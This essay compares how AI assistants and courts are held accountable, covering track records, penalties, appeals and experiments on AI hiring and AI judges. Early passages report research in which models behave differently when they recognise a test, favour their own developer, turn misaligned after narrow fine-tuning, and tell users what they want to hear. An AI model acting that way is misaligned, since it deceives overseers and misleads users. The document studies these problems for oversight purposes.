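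That assumption is risky even for small updates. Kaplan cites research in which training a model to write insecure computer code also led it to produce claims, in answer to unrelated questions, that AI should enslave humanity. Outsiders may not know about a change, either. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) put the same questions to five chatbot set-ups twice a day for 30 days. The answers were fairly stable apart from shifts caused by three changes in the services, which left little or no trace in the interface. An update that improves a model can also make its record out of date. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found that a model showed far more harmful than helpful behaviours in August 2025 and the reverse in October, under the same name.

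Every judge on a court may retire over twenty years, but the statutes, precedents and right to appeal remain. New judges usually arrive a few at a time, and higher courts can overrule them. A court's record is therefore partly evidence about its rules, and it keeps some of its value when the judges change. The record is less informative if a government rewrites the rules or replaces many judges at once.

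Developers also have written rules that outlast any one model, but a model might not follow them. OpenAI's rules forbid its assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through selective emphasis. Yet Finke and Casper found that models from four developers, including OpenAI, were more lenient toward their own developer.

A developer's procedure for testing updates could have a track record of its own. Suppose the last 20 updates it approved introduced no serious fault. If updates are independent and equally risky, the chance of a serious fault in the next one could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. (This uses the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/20), because the rule of three is less accurate with so few cases.) Even with no serious faults, a developer would need a long time to build a reassuring record.

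A record can also mislead even about the version that testers examined, if the model recognises a test and behaves differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three big developers did better than its predecessors.

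The evidence is mixed on whether models that recognise a test behave differently because of it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments in which manipulating models' awareness of being tested changed their safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied from model to model. Adding or removing explicit statements of awareness had at most small effects on the answers of some openly available models. Test results may therefore overstate how safe a model is, but nobody can yet correct them by a standard amount.

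Ordinary settings can also affect how a model behaves. Kaplan retrained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, it behaved no worse than a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning turned off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A tester who used only the reasoning mode would have passed the model, and an operator who then turned reasoning off to save money would have given users a worse-behaved one.

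Restaurants also behave differently when they expect an inspector, which is why inspectors come unannounced. The equivalent for AI assistants would be to sample real conversations, much as Ofcom now samples complaints that the BBC has closed. Users would lose some privacy unless developers found a way to prevent it.

### When slanting an answer pays

Unlike a track record, a penalty works through the operator's incentives. Suppose an operator would gain G by slanting an answer, an overseer would detect the slant with probability q, and the penalty would be P. An operator that cares only about its average profit will slant the answer if G is greater than q × P. If the gain is $1 million and the penalty is $20 million, the chance of detection has to exceed 5% to deter the operator. Unlike a test score, the threat also applies to versions of the system that nobody has tested yet.

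The 5% threshold falls to 4.8% if the overseer also confiscates the gain, and doubles to 10% if courts throw out half of the penalties. False accusations also raise it, because an operator is deterred only by the extra risk that comes from slanting. Suppose the overseer penalises 6% of operators that slant their answers but also, by mistake, 3% of those that don't. Slanting then adds only three percentage points of risk, or $600,000 in expected penalties, which is less than the gain even though detection exceeds 5%. Institutional trust in an operator thus depends partly on how accurate its overseer is.

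Even 5% may be hard to reach. An auditor who checks 100 random answers has an 87% chance of seeing at least one of the 2% that involve the owner's interests. But if the slant shows only when hundreds of answers are compared, the auditor will probably miss it.

The inequality also assumes that slanting is a decision. Finke and Casper could not determine whether developers had made their models partial on purpose or by accident, or whether the models had developed the tendency by themselves. A penalty can't deter bias that nobody chose, but it can give developers a reason to look for it and remove it. Whether it does depends on how lawmakers write the rule. If the rule punishes only bias that the developer knew about, the developer may be safer not looking.

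The calculation is least reassuring when the owner has influence over the overseer. If that influence cuts the chance of detection to 0.1%, the penalty for a slant worth $1 million would have to exceed $1 billion, and the same overseer would probably decide whether to impose it.

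## Courts: field studies of fair procedure and public acceptance

Courts regularly hear cases against the governments that appoint and pay their judges. Secure tenure, which Scotland's temporary judges lacked, protects a judge who rules against a minister.

But a judge nobody can sack could be careless or biased, and courts rely on other arrangements to prevent that. In an adversarial hearing, each side presents evidence and attacks the other side's, so somebody with a strong motive to find a flaw examines every claim. The judge then gives public reasons, which show the losing party where the ruling might be wrong, and that party can appeal. Courts also depend on others to enforce their decisions. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1788 that the judiciary would be the least dangerous branch of the US government because it controlled neither the army nor the money. If officials and the public stopped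 complying, a court could do little, so judges have reason to care whether people accept their rulings.

These arrangements might make rulings more accurate, or they might only make people more willing to accept them. The argument that appeals improve accuracy rests mostly on economic theory, while the evidence on acceptance comes from surveys and field trials.

### How appeals find errors

Shavell's *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995) argues that appeals are a cheap way to find mistakes because they use what losing parties already know about whether the ruling was wrong. Suppose a court makes 100 rulings and 10 of them are wrong. An appeal costs the loser 30 to bring and is worth 100 if it succeeds. The appeal court reverses 80% of the wrong rulings that reach it, but also 10% of the right ones. Losers whom the court wronged can expect to gain 80 from an appeal, so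 they pay the 30. The other losers can expect only 10, so they don't appeal. The appeal court therefore hears 10 cases and corrects 8, leaving 2 errors.

The ten appeals cost the appellants 300 in total, which is 3 for each of the original 100 cases. To do as well by holding better trials in the first place, the court would have to remove eight of its ten errors for about 3 extra per trial. (This leaves out what the appeals cost the other side and the appeal court.)

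The result depends on the price of an appeal. Shavell (1996) argues in *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process”* that only the wronged will appeal if an appeal costs less than they can expect to gain but more than the other losers can. If an appeal cost 5 in the example, all 100 losers would appeal. The appeal court would correct eight errors but overturn nine of the 90 correct rulings, leaving 11 errors, one more than with no appeals. Adding a fee of between 5 and 75 would deter the other losers but not the wronged. If an appeal cost 90, nobody would appeal, and a subsidy of between 10 and 80 would lead only the wronged to do so. Free and effortless appeals are therefore not always best. The same would hold for complaints about an AI assistant's answers if the reviewers sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones.

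The more important condition is that losers can tell whether the court wronged them. If only five of ten wronged losers realise it and appeal, and the appeal court corrects four of those rulings, six errors remain. Parties to a lawsuit are unusually well placed to spot errors. They often know the facts first-hand, they have heard the other side's case, and many have a lawyer who can read the judge's reasons. When an AI assistant wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify for a benefit, that person usually has none of these advantages, so an appeals process would do little for them without another way to find errors.

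Even in courts, the decision to appeal doesn't seem to separate wronged losers from other losers as well as it does in the example. Shavell (2010) reports in *On the Design of the Appeals Process* that about three-quarters of US appeals fail, whereas 80% succeed in the example. If the appeal court were as accurate as the one in the example, a success rate of one quarter would mean that only about 21% of appellants had been wronged. Out of every 100 appeals, the court would then correct 17 errors and create 8. The real figures may be better or worse, since nobody has an independent list of wrong rulings. Some failed appeals may also come from people the trial court wronged, because an appeal court can miss errors.

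Shavell argues that people appeal too often partly because they don't pay the court's costs or the other side's. He proposes letting them ask for a quick review before a full appeal. Suppose a full appeal costs society $100,000, a quick review costs $20,000 and correcting a ruling is worth $250,000. A case with a 25% chance of success isn't worth a full appeal, because the expected benefit is only $62,500. But if a quick review can sort cases into those with a 90% chance and those with a 10% chance, it will put this case in the promising group 18.75% of the time. A full appeal is then worth $125,000 after its own cost, so the review is worth about $23,400 on average, slightly more than it costs. For a case with a 15% chance, the review is worth only about $7,800, so the loser should drop the case.

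Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, objected that if only people who were wrongly ruled against appeal, a rational appeal judge should infer that every appellant is right and reverse every ruling. Every loser would then have a reason to appeal, and appeals would no longer separate wrong rulings from right ones. Shavell replied that appeal judges base their decisions on what happened at trial, and that lawyers would consider it unseemly, and perhaps grounds for reversal, if a judge cited the appeal itself as evidence of error. This reply is convincing for courts because their rules of evidence are strict. A company's complaints team has no such rules and could easily start conceding or rejecting every complaint.

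### Judges who expect an appeal

Appeals can also prevent errors, because judges dislike being overruled. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) presents a basic model in which the appeal court always finds the right answer, so a party appeals whenever the ruling is off by more than the cost of an appeal. If the right award is 100 and an appeal costs 30, a biased judge can award anything from 70 to 130 without prompting an appeal. Lowering the cost of an appeal narrows this range. Judges in this model always stay just inside the range, so the possibility of an appeal improves rulings even though nobody ever brings one.

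Shavell contrasts this with random checks on judges, which work only if someone pays to carry them out. Audits of an assistant's answers also have to be paid for, but unlike appeals, they don't depend on the affected person noticing the error.

Appeals work less well when only one side can bring them. Shavell gives the example of the US Social Security Administration, whose decisions only the benefit claimant can contest. The threat of appeal discourages officials from paying too little but not from paying too much, since no claimant will appeal a generous award. AI assistants have a similar problem, because a user who gets a wrong but welcome answer has no reason to complain. If developers corrected only the errors users reported, they could well end up with an assistant that tells people what they want to hear.

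Appeals might even make judges less careful. Chopard, Marion and Roussey (2014), in *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, model a judge who wants both to avoid being overruled and to see the right final outcome. Fear of being overruled makes the judge work harder, but a judge who mainly wants the right outcome can put in less effort because the appeal court will catch some mistakes. In the model, the overall effect on errors is ambiguous.

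In the worked example, when every wronged loser appeals, 80% of errors disappear, so the judge would have to go from 10 errors to 50 before appeals did more harm than good. When only half of them appeal, 40% of errors disappear, and a rise from 10 to 17 would be enough. Relying on a later check is therefore most dangerous where people rarely notice errors.

### Control and respect

People also care how a court treats them, apart from whether they win. In 1975 the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker argued that this is because people want control. In their account, people who go to court leave the decision to a judge but can still influence it by presenting evidence, so they value the chance to do so. In 1988 Allan Lind and Tom Tyler offered another explanation, that people take their treatment as a sign of their standing in the community, so being heard matters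 to them even when it doesn't change the result.

The two accounts disagree about people who get to speak only after the decision. Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley studied this in a 1990 laboratory experiment, in which 179 undergraduates worked towards a goal that the experimenter set. Some students could give their opinion of the goal beforehand, some could give it only once it was too late to matter, and some couldn't give it at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure was the fairest, but those who spoke too late still thought it was fairer than those who never spoke did. The effect therefore seems to come partly from control and partly from something like respect.

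The students who spoke too late had no influence on the goal, yet they thought better of the procedure, much as users might prefer an assistant with an appeal button that did nothing. (Researchers have since run experiments on hearings with AI judges, where the same problem arises.)

The classic field study is Tyler's Chicago survey, reported in *What Is Procedural Justice?* (Tyler, 1988). Interviewers telephoned 1,575 residents in the spring of 1984, and Tyler analysed the answers of 652 who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Only 23%, about 150 people, had been to court. Another 47% had called the police for help, and the police had stopped the other 31%.

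Tyler asked people how well each encounter had turned out, how fair it had been, and what they thought of the authorities. After accounting for how favourable the outcome and treatment were, judgments of fairness explained an average of 24% of the remaining variation in satisfaction and opinions. Favourability explained only about 1% of the variation that remained after accounting for fairness.

Such results do not prove that losers will accept a fair process, although people often cite them as proof. The 24% combines the fairness of the procedure with the fairness of the outcome, and the two were closely related, with an average correlation of 0.61. People also rated the fairness of an encounter in the same interview in which they reported their satisfaction, so some may have decided that the process was fair because they liked the result.

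Tyler found seven things that contributed independently to a sense of fair procedure: the authorities' effort to be fair, their honesty, their ethical conduct, the chance to state one's case, the quality of the decision, the absence of bias, and the chance to have errors corrected. Tyler measured the last of these by asking whether people knew of any agency where they could have complained about unfair treatment, and only a third did. Because this question measures awareness of a complaints body, not whether the body ever corrected anything, it can't show that real appeals earn more trust than appeals that exist only for show.

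Tyler's interviewers questioned 804 of the original respondents again a year later. This let Tyler adjust for what people had thought of the authorities before their latest encounter, and fair treatment still went with more favourable views afterwards. The adjustment makes the result more convincing, though it doesn't rule out other differences between people who report fair and unfair treatment.

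Later research suggests that procedure has a narrower role. Brockner and Wiesenfeld's *An integrative framework* (1996) reports that people's satisfaction with an outcome depends more on whether the outcome was fair, while their opinion of the institution depends more on whether the procedure was fair. A tenant evicted after a careful hearing may be as unhappy as one evicted after a careless hearing, but think better of the court. That opinion may matter more to a court that depends on public acceptance over many years.

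### Whether fair treatment causes acceptance

The police have used this research more than the courts have. Tyler (2015) argues that belief in the legitimacy of the police and the law influences people's compliance at least as much as fear of punishment does. If so, officers who treat people fairly should also make them more likely to obey the law.

Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, accept that perceived fairness, legitimacy and compliance tend to go together, but they doubt that one causes the next. They think people's opinions of the police come from a lifetime of family, community and historical influences. Someone who grew up in a neighbourhood with a history of police abuse may see an ordinary stop as disrespectful and feel less obliged to obey the law, and a more polite officer might not change either. They also doubt that courtesy prevents robberies,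 since almost everyone already agrees that robbery is wrong. They still favour fair treatment because they think it has value whether or not it reduces crime.

Randomised trials can test part of this. *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2012) reports a trial in Queensland, Australia, that randomly assigned 60 roadside breath-testing operations to either business as usual or a script based on procedural justice. The usual encounter took about 20 seconds, according to *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy* (Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues). The script had officers talk about road deaths, show respect and neutrality, and let drivers speak. These encounters took so much longer that 300 of them filled a four-hour operation and exhausted the officers.

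The drivers who got the script were 1.24 times as likely to say that their views on drink-driving had changed. Their satisfaction was 0.18 standard deviations higher, so the average driver who got the script was more satisfied than about 57% of those who did not. Self-reported compliance differed by only 0.07 standard deviations. Few drivers returned the paper questionnaire, so those who did may not have been typical.

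MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, repeated the experiment in Scotland and got a different result. During a police road safety campaign in December 2013 and January 2014, the researchers gave officers in the experimental group a checklist of messages to convey and written material for drivers. The drivers these officers dealt with considered their treatment less fair than the control group did and were less satisfied with it. The researchers found no statistically significant effect on general trust in the police or on police legitimacy.

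In *The Scottish Community Engagement Trial*, a presentation on what went wrong, MacQueen and Bradford mention problems with police culture and with how fairly officers felt their own organisation treated them. They also note that the Scottish police started from a fairly high level of legitimacy, which left less room for improvement. Drivers may well notice when an officer resents the checklist he or she is reading out. If so, the trial tested how officers reacted to a new instruction as much as it tested fair treatment. MacQueen and Bradford say it is hard to separate an intervention from the organisation that delivers it.

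The doctoral thesis *Procedural justice theory and the black box of causality* defends the theory with data from the Scottish trial and several other experiments. It estimates how much of an encounter's effect on legitimacy works through perceived fairness, and concludes that fairness is central. This is some evidence against Nagin and Telep's scepticism. But such estimates usually depend on strong assumptions, because researchers can randomise what an officer does but not how fair a driver thinks it is.

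Both trials studied brief roadside encounters with police. A breath test involves no dispute between two parties and no written reasons, and most drivers had nothing to appeal against. The trials therefore provide little evidence about the arrangements that make courts answerable. They do show that a fair-sounding script can fail, which matters for AI assistants because a developer can easily make an assistant polite and attentive without making it more answerable.

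### The US Supreme Court after Dobbs

A court also needs the acceptance of people who took no part in the case and dislike the result. Political scientists distinguish satisfaction with what an institution does (specific support) from a longer-lasting attachment to the institution itself (diffuse support). James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira argued that the US Supreme Court had plenty of diffuse support. They thought that even a controversial ruling exposes people to robes and other symbols of impartial justice, which remind them that a court is different from a legislature. With Lester Spence, they found that the court's legitimacy had survived *Bush v. Gore*, the ruling that decided the 2000 presidential election.

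*Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, which ended the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022, did more damage. Gibson concluded in *Losing Legitimacy* (2024) that the ruling had substantially reduced the court's institutional support. This is strong evidence against the more optimistic version of the theory, especially because Gibson helped develop it.

In Gallup's polls, approval of the US Supreme Court fell from 58% in July 2020 to 40% in September 2021, well before *Dobbs*, and was 43% in July 2022, a month after the ruling. But from September 2021 to July 2022, approval rose from 45% to 74% among Republicans and fell from 36% to 13% among Democrats. In July 2025 overall approval was 39%, then the lowest since Gallup began asking in 2000, with 75% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats approving. The Pew Research Center asks whether people have a favourable view of the court,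 and the share who do fell from 70% in August 2020 to 48% in August 2025.

Republicans and Democrats were judging the same court, which followed much the same procedure as before, so procedure can't easily explain why their opinions moved in opposite directions. A draft of the ruling leaked in May 2022, but the leak is unlikely to have raised the court's standing among Republicans. The outcome seems to matter a great deal to people who only read about a ruling in the news. A developer should probably expect the same if its assistant has to answer contested political questions, however fair the process behind the answers.

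Approval ratings mostly measure specific support, though, and many people who disapprove of a court still think everyone should obey it. *Dobbs* wasn't a very demanding test of that belief, because it left each state free to keep abortion legal. A ruling that required its opponents to do something they strongly objected to would better test how far they still accept the court's authority.

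## Experiments on people judged by AI: hearings, appeals and human decision-makers

Many employers now use AI to screen job applications, and it may reject an applicant before any human reads the application. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, cite surveys in which the share of US organisations using AI for personnel tasks rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. They asked what would make such a system acceptable to the people it judges, and whether those people want an appeal only because it can correct mistakes.

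In a conjoint experiment, survey participants choose between options whose features vary at random. In one such experiment, 1,919 people looking for work in the United States each saw eight pairs of hiring systems and picked the system in each pair that they would rather have evaluate them. The systems differed in who made the decision: the AI alone, a human choosing among applicants the AI had let through, or a human who received the AI's suggestions. They also differed in the share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%). Each system either had or lacked each of four other features: an explanation, a human evaluation from the start (an opt-out), human review after a rejection (an appeal) and an independent audit for bias.

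Each feature varied independently, so the systems with and without an appeal were otherwise alike on average. Participants chose 57.9% of the systems with an appeal and 42.3% of those without, so the appeal raised the probability of being chosen by about 16 percentage points. In half of the pairs, both systems had an appeal or neither did, so the appeal couldn't affect the choice. When only one system had an appeal, participants must therefore have picked it about 66% of the time, which is 50% plus the 16-point effect.

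| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the probability of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 0.29 |
| A human makes the final decision | 0.27 |
| Applicants can appeal | 0.16 |
| Applicants can opt out of the AI | 0.13 |
| Applicants get an explanation | 0.13 |
| An independent body audits for bias | 0.07 |

Applicants valued having a human make the final decision about as much as removing two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. They valued the audit least, perhaps because no applicant can use it to reopen their own case. But an audit can find a pattern of bias that no single applicant could see, so the safeguard applicants prefer may not be the one that protects them most.

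### Whether an appeal is worth more when errors are common

If people want an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, they should want it more when mistakes are common. Suppose applicants expect appeals to reverse half of all wrongful rejections. An appeal then lowers the error rate from 10% to 5% in the most accurate systems and from 30% to 15% in the least accurate. In the experiment, each additional percentage point of error lowered a system's probability of being chosen by about 0.014. An appeal should therefore raise that probability by about 0.07 in the most accurate systems and 0.21 in the least accurate, a difference of 0.14.

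The actual increase was 0.001. A small study can easily miss a real effect, so Wang and colleagues also used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. Before looking at the data, they announced that they would treat a change of less than 0.05 as negligible. To pass the test, the 90% confidence interval had to lie entirely between −0.05 and 0.05. For the appeal, it ran from −0.020 to 0.022, which rules out anything close to 0.14. The opt-out and the audit also passed.

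Error correction also doesn't easily explain why people valued the appeal so much in the most accurate systems, which had a 10% error rate. The appeal raised the probability of such a system being chosen by 0.15, about as much as cutting the error rate by 10 or 11 percentage points, but correcting every error would cut it by only 10. This comparison is rough, because Wang and colleagues warn against treating the effects as exchange rates and didn't test error rates below 10%.

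None of this refutes the error-correction account. Participants read that human review was available, but not how well it worked. They may have assumed that an employer with a bad AI system would also have bad reviewers, and so expected appeals to fix a smaller share of errors when the error rate was higher. They may also have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was more accurate than its stated error rate suggested. They probably didn't overlook the error rate, since it strongly affected their choices and 92% correctly recalled that it had varied.

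Wang and colleagues think the results fit the view from procedural justice research that people value fair treatment partly as a sign of respect. The results could also reflect a wish for some control. In an earlier experiment they cite, people were far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when they could not adjust them enough to improve them much.

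People may also want human review because it gives them a second chance to win. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, suggest that people prefer human reviewers because humans seem easier to influence. They found that people who wanted more control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Unqualified applicants have as much reason as qualified ones to want a reviewer they can influence, even if the AI rarely rejects qualified people. If this is a common motive, many people whom the system judged correctly will appeal. On Shavell's account of courts, those are the appeals that turn right decisions into wrong ones.

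Participants also cared little about when the human got involved. If the AI only makes suggestions, a human can accept a qualified applicant whom the AI would have rejected, but if the AI screens applications first, the human never sees that applicant. Participants preferred the suggestions-only arrangement by only 0.03, and the preference didn't grow with the error rate. An employer could therefore put a human at the end of the process, too late to correct the AI's wrongful rejections, and still get about 90% of the benefit as applicants see it.

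### Hearings and reasons from an AI judge

People who go to court, unlike most job applicants, expect a hearing. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested whether a hearing before a machine would seem worth having. In September 2020, 1,710 Americans each read one story in which John Smith sought a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every story. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether an outsider could follow the reasoning. In hearings before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words.

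Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human on average. A hearing added 0.30 points, and so did reasoning that an outsider could follow. A second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story, with 5,086 people. The algorithm scored 0.58 points lower than the human, about a third of a standard deviation, and the hearing and the clear reasoning each added about 0.29. A hearing did not help the algorithm significantly less than the human, so people didn't regard a hearing before a machine as pointless.

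Chen and colleagues conclude that better procedure could close the gap between algorithms and human decision-makers. An algorithm that offers a hearing and clear reasoning would score about the same as a human who offers neither, but roughly half a point below a human who offers both. The first comparison is reasonable only where the human alternative is a hard-to-follow decision made on paper, without a hearing, as it may be for many small claims.

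The researchers also asked what participants believed about each judge, to see which beliefs explained the gap in the bail story. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of it and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. Beliefs about whether the judge understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and beliefs about whether John felt he had a voice for only 2%. All the participants had read that the decision-maker, human or algorithm, was highly accurate, but they evidently found this harder to believe of the algorithm.

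Chen and colleagues infer that the gap may shrink or vanish where people can see figures showing that algorithms are more accurate. That may be too optimistic, because their percentages depend on the assumption that, after adjusting for trust in legal authorities, nothing else affects both a person's beliefs about accuracy and their fairness rating. Someone who dislikes the idea of a robot judge might rate it low on both accuracy and fairness, and better figures might not change their mind. Both experiments also predate ChatGPT. People might find a hearing before an assistant that can ask questions and respond to the answers more worthwhile, or more unsettling, than dictating to a computer.

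In these stories, participants read only that someone could follow the reasoning. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed people the actual reasons. They asked 4,250 people in Germany to rate official letters refusing an asylum seeker's request to move closer to his sister, a mother's request for a bilingual daycare place, and a student's application for a master's degree. Some letters had a human signature, and others stated that the decision was fully automated.

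When the letters gave no reasons, the automated ones scored about 0.58 points lower than the human ones on a seven-point scale. When they gave a specific reason, such as a lack of free places at all the daycare centres the mother had chosen, the gap fell to 0.17. The specific reason raised the scores of automated letters by 1.2 points and those of human letters by 0.8. Overall, scores did not differ significantly between letters that explained why the application had failed and letters that explained what would have made it succeed.

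Some letters stated only that the decision followed the "applicable regulations", which gives the applicant no useful information. This still added 0.3 points to the automated letters, about a quarter of what a specific reason added, and 0.4 points to the human ones, nearly half of what a specific reason added.

A specific reason has a practical advantage, because the mother can check it by ringing the daycare centres. But the participants couldn't check it, and they would presumably have given the same ratings if it had been false. This is a bigger concern now that a language model can easily write a specific and plausible reason for any refusal, whether or not that reason played a part in the decision.

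### How much the human has to do

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, found less of a role for beliefs about accuracy. They asked 1,598 people from a US online marketplace about three kinds of public decision: predicting where violent crime will occur so that police can patrol there, admitting pupils to a school, and choosing where to settle refugees. Each participant read about one of four ways of dividing the work between a human and an algorithm. The average fairness ratings, again from 1 to 7, were:

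- 5.20 when the human always did their own analysis as well as using the algorithm's
- 4.89 when the human worked alone
- 4.84 when the human usually just followed the algorithm
- 4.64 when the algorithm decided alone

Participants thought the algorithm alone was about as accurate as the human alone, with ratings of 4.83 and 4.90, but considered it less fair. Beliefs about accuracy therefore couldn't explain their dislike of full automation, though these beliefs partly explained why they liked the combination of a careful human and an algorithm.

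This conflicts with the study of AI judges less than it seems. Even in that study, 71% of the gap came from something other than beliefs about accuracy. The participants also had different information. Those who read about John Smith knew he had lost, which may have made them wonder whether the judge had made a mistake, while Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants rated a procedure without knowing how any case had turned out.

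The human who usually just followed the algorithm got about the same rating as the human who worked alone. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach take this to mean that governments could delegate a good deal of work to algorithms without seeming less fair. This is less reassuring for the people being judged, because Wang and colleagues cite research in which human reviewers deferred to the recommendations they were supposed to check, or made decisions less accurate when they intervened. Participants gave higher ratings when they knew that the human always did a separate analysis. But a real school applicant can't see whether the admissions board studied the file or just approved the algorithm's suggestion.

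Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, presented 267 people with a loan application. Being able to contest the decision made the process seem fairer, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight did. A plausible explanation, from Wang and colleagues, is that a human who supervises an algorithm matters less to people than a human who makes the decision.

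The sample may also have been too small to detect an effect of human oversight. If half of the 267 people read about oversight and half didn't, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about a third of a standard deviation. The difference between the human alone and the algorithm alone in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment was only about half that size. The loan study is therefore better evidence that contestability matters than that oversight has no effect.

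### Who is asked, and about which humans

People's preference for human decisions also depends on who the humans are. In the policing scenario, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants rated the human police officer at 4.51 and the algorithm at 4.50. The researchers suggest that police violence, such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020, had reduced trust in officers. They also describe an experiment by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested Black citizens were underrepresented in the local force. They cite another study in which students thought an algorithm would handle university admissions more fairly than a committee would. People who expect officials to be biased against them may well prefer a machine.

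Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, found that welfare claimants, who depend on a government's decisions more than most people do, were warier of AI than other people were. Participants chose between public servants and AI systems that would process claims faster but wrongly reject more of them, marking their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). The study had 987 participants in the United States and 1,462 in Britain, but only about half answered for themselves. The rest had to guess how the other group, claimants or non-claimants, would answer.

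On average, the Americans accepted 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved, and the British accepted 5. But claimants were less willing than others to let the AI decide, by 5.9 points on the scale in the United States and 5.7 in Britain. Only about a fifth of the US sample were claimants, so the overall average was about 1 point from the non-claimants' average and nearly 5 points from the claimants'. A government that designed its system around the overall average would mostly follow the wishes of people who don't use it.

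Non-claimants also overestimated how willing claimants would be to accept AI, by 6.4 points in the United States and 4.2 in Britain, where the researchers paid people for accurate guesses. British claimants guessed non-claimants' views fairly accurately. Many experiments on AI decisions, including the study of AI judges, ask people to judge how a system treats somebody else. If the same misunderstanding is common elsewhere, those experiments may understate how much the people affected object. Wang and colleagues' experiment has the advantage that job seekers chose a system for themselves.

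The British participants leaned towards public servants even when they read that the AI was just as fast and accurate, which supports the view that people care about more than accuracy. But the preference was slight, with an average answer of 45.4, where 50 would have been neutral. In the hiring experiment, when one system left the decision to the AI and the other gave it to a human, participants chose the human about 77% of the time. The form of the question probably explains part of the difference between the two results. In a forced choice, someone who only slightly prefers a human will still pick the human every time if the two systems are otherwise equal.

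The studies' findings on appeals also differ. Some of the British participants read that claimants could seek redress if they felt a rejection was unfair. These participants were more likely to believe an appeal was possible, but no more willing to let the AI decide. In the hiring experiment, an appeal had a clear effect.

One likely reason is that the job seekers saw systems with and without an appeal side by side, which draws attention to the difference. The British participants either read about redress or didn't, and many of those who didn't may have assumed it existed. The stakes also differed, because a rejected job applicant can apply elsewhere during an appeal, while a claimant with no money for food can't wait, so even a successful appeal may come too late. The hiring experiment mentioned no delay or cost. In a 2022 study of reviews of refused loans, cited by Wang and colleagues,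 people gave more weight to the type and speed of the review than to who carried it out.

### Whether the appeals work

Nobody in these experiments could actually appeal, so the results can't show whether appeals work.

Real appeals processes can be very poor. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users who had dealt with content moderation, in which platforms review and remove posts. Some platforms offered no review. Many of the 230 users who appealed ran into difficulties. Platforms often gave no instructions on how to start an appeal, and some users who asked for a review never got an answer. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to take part, so the survey can't show how common these problems are. But a platform that ignores its appeals could truthfully describe them as "available", the word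 the job seekers saw.

A steady flow of job applications is only weak evidence that applicants accept an employer's selection system, because people who need a job can't be choosy about how they are selected. In the hiring study, 7.8% of participants doubted that employers had the right to decide this way but intended to apply anyway. Applications also don't show that the system's appeals correct mistakes.

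An employer could measure how well appeals correct its AI's mistakes by asking recruiters to reassess a random sample of the applicants the AI rejected, without telling them what the AI had decided. It could then count how many of the wrongly rejected applicants had appealed and how many had won. Suppose the AI wrongly rejects 100 out of 1,000 qualified applicants, 30 of them appeal and 15 win. Appeals have then lowered the error rate for qualified applicants from 10% to 8.5%.

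According to the hiring experiment's figures, removing 1.5 percentage points of error raises the probability that applicants choose a system by about 0.02, while announcing an appeal raises it by about 0.15. An employer that wants to please applicants therefore gains much more from offering an appeal than from making sure it works.

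## Experiments and surveys on people advised by AI

Safeguards might matter less for advice than for decisions, because users can reject advice. Someone who asks an AI assistant about a rash can ignore the answer, try another assistant or see a doctor, but a job applicant can't ignore a rejection. Advice also leaves the decision to the user, so the user has no one else's decision to appeal.

The veto only helps people who can tell good advice from bad. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 US adults, only 20% said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. And if a user acts on bad advice, the developer can say that the user chose to follow it. Safeguards for advice therefore have to work largely before people act, by helping them decide what to rely on, as certificates and citations are meant to do.

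### Medical advice

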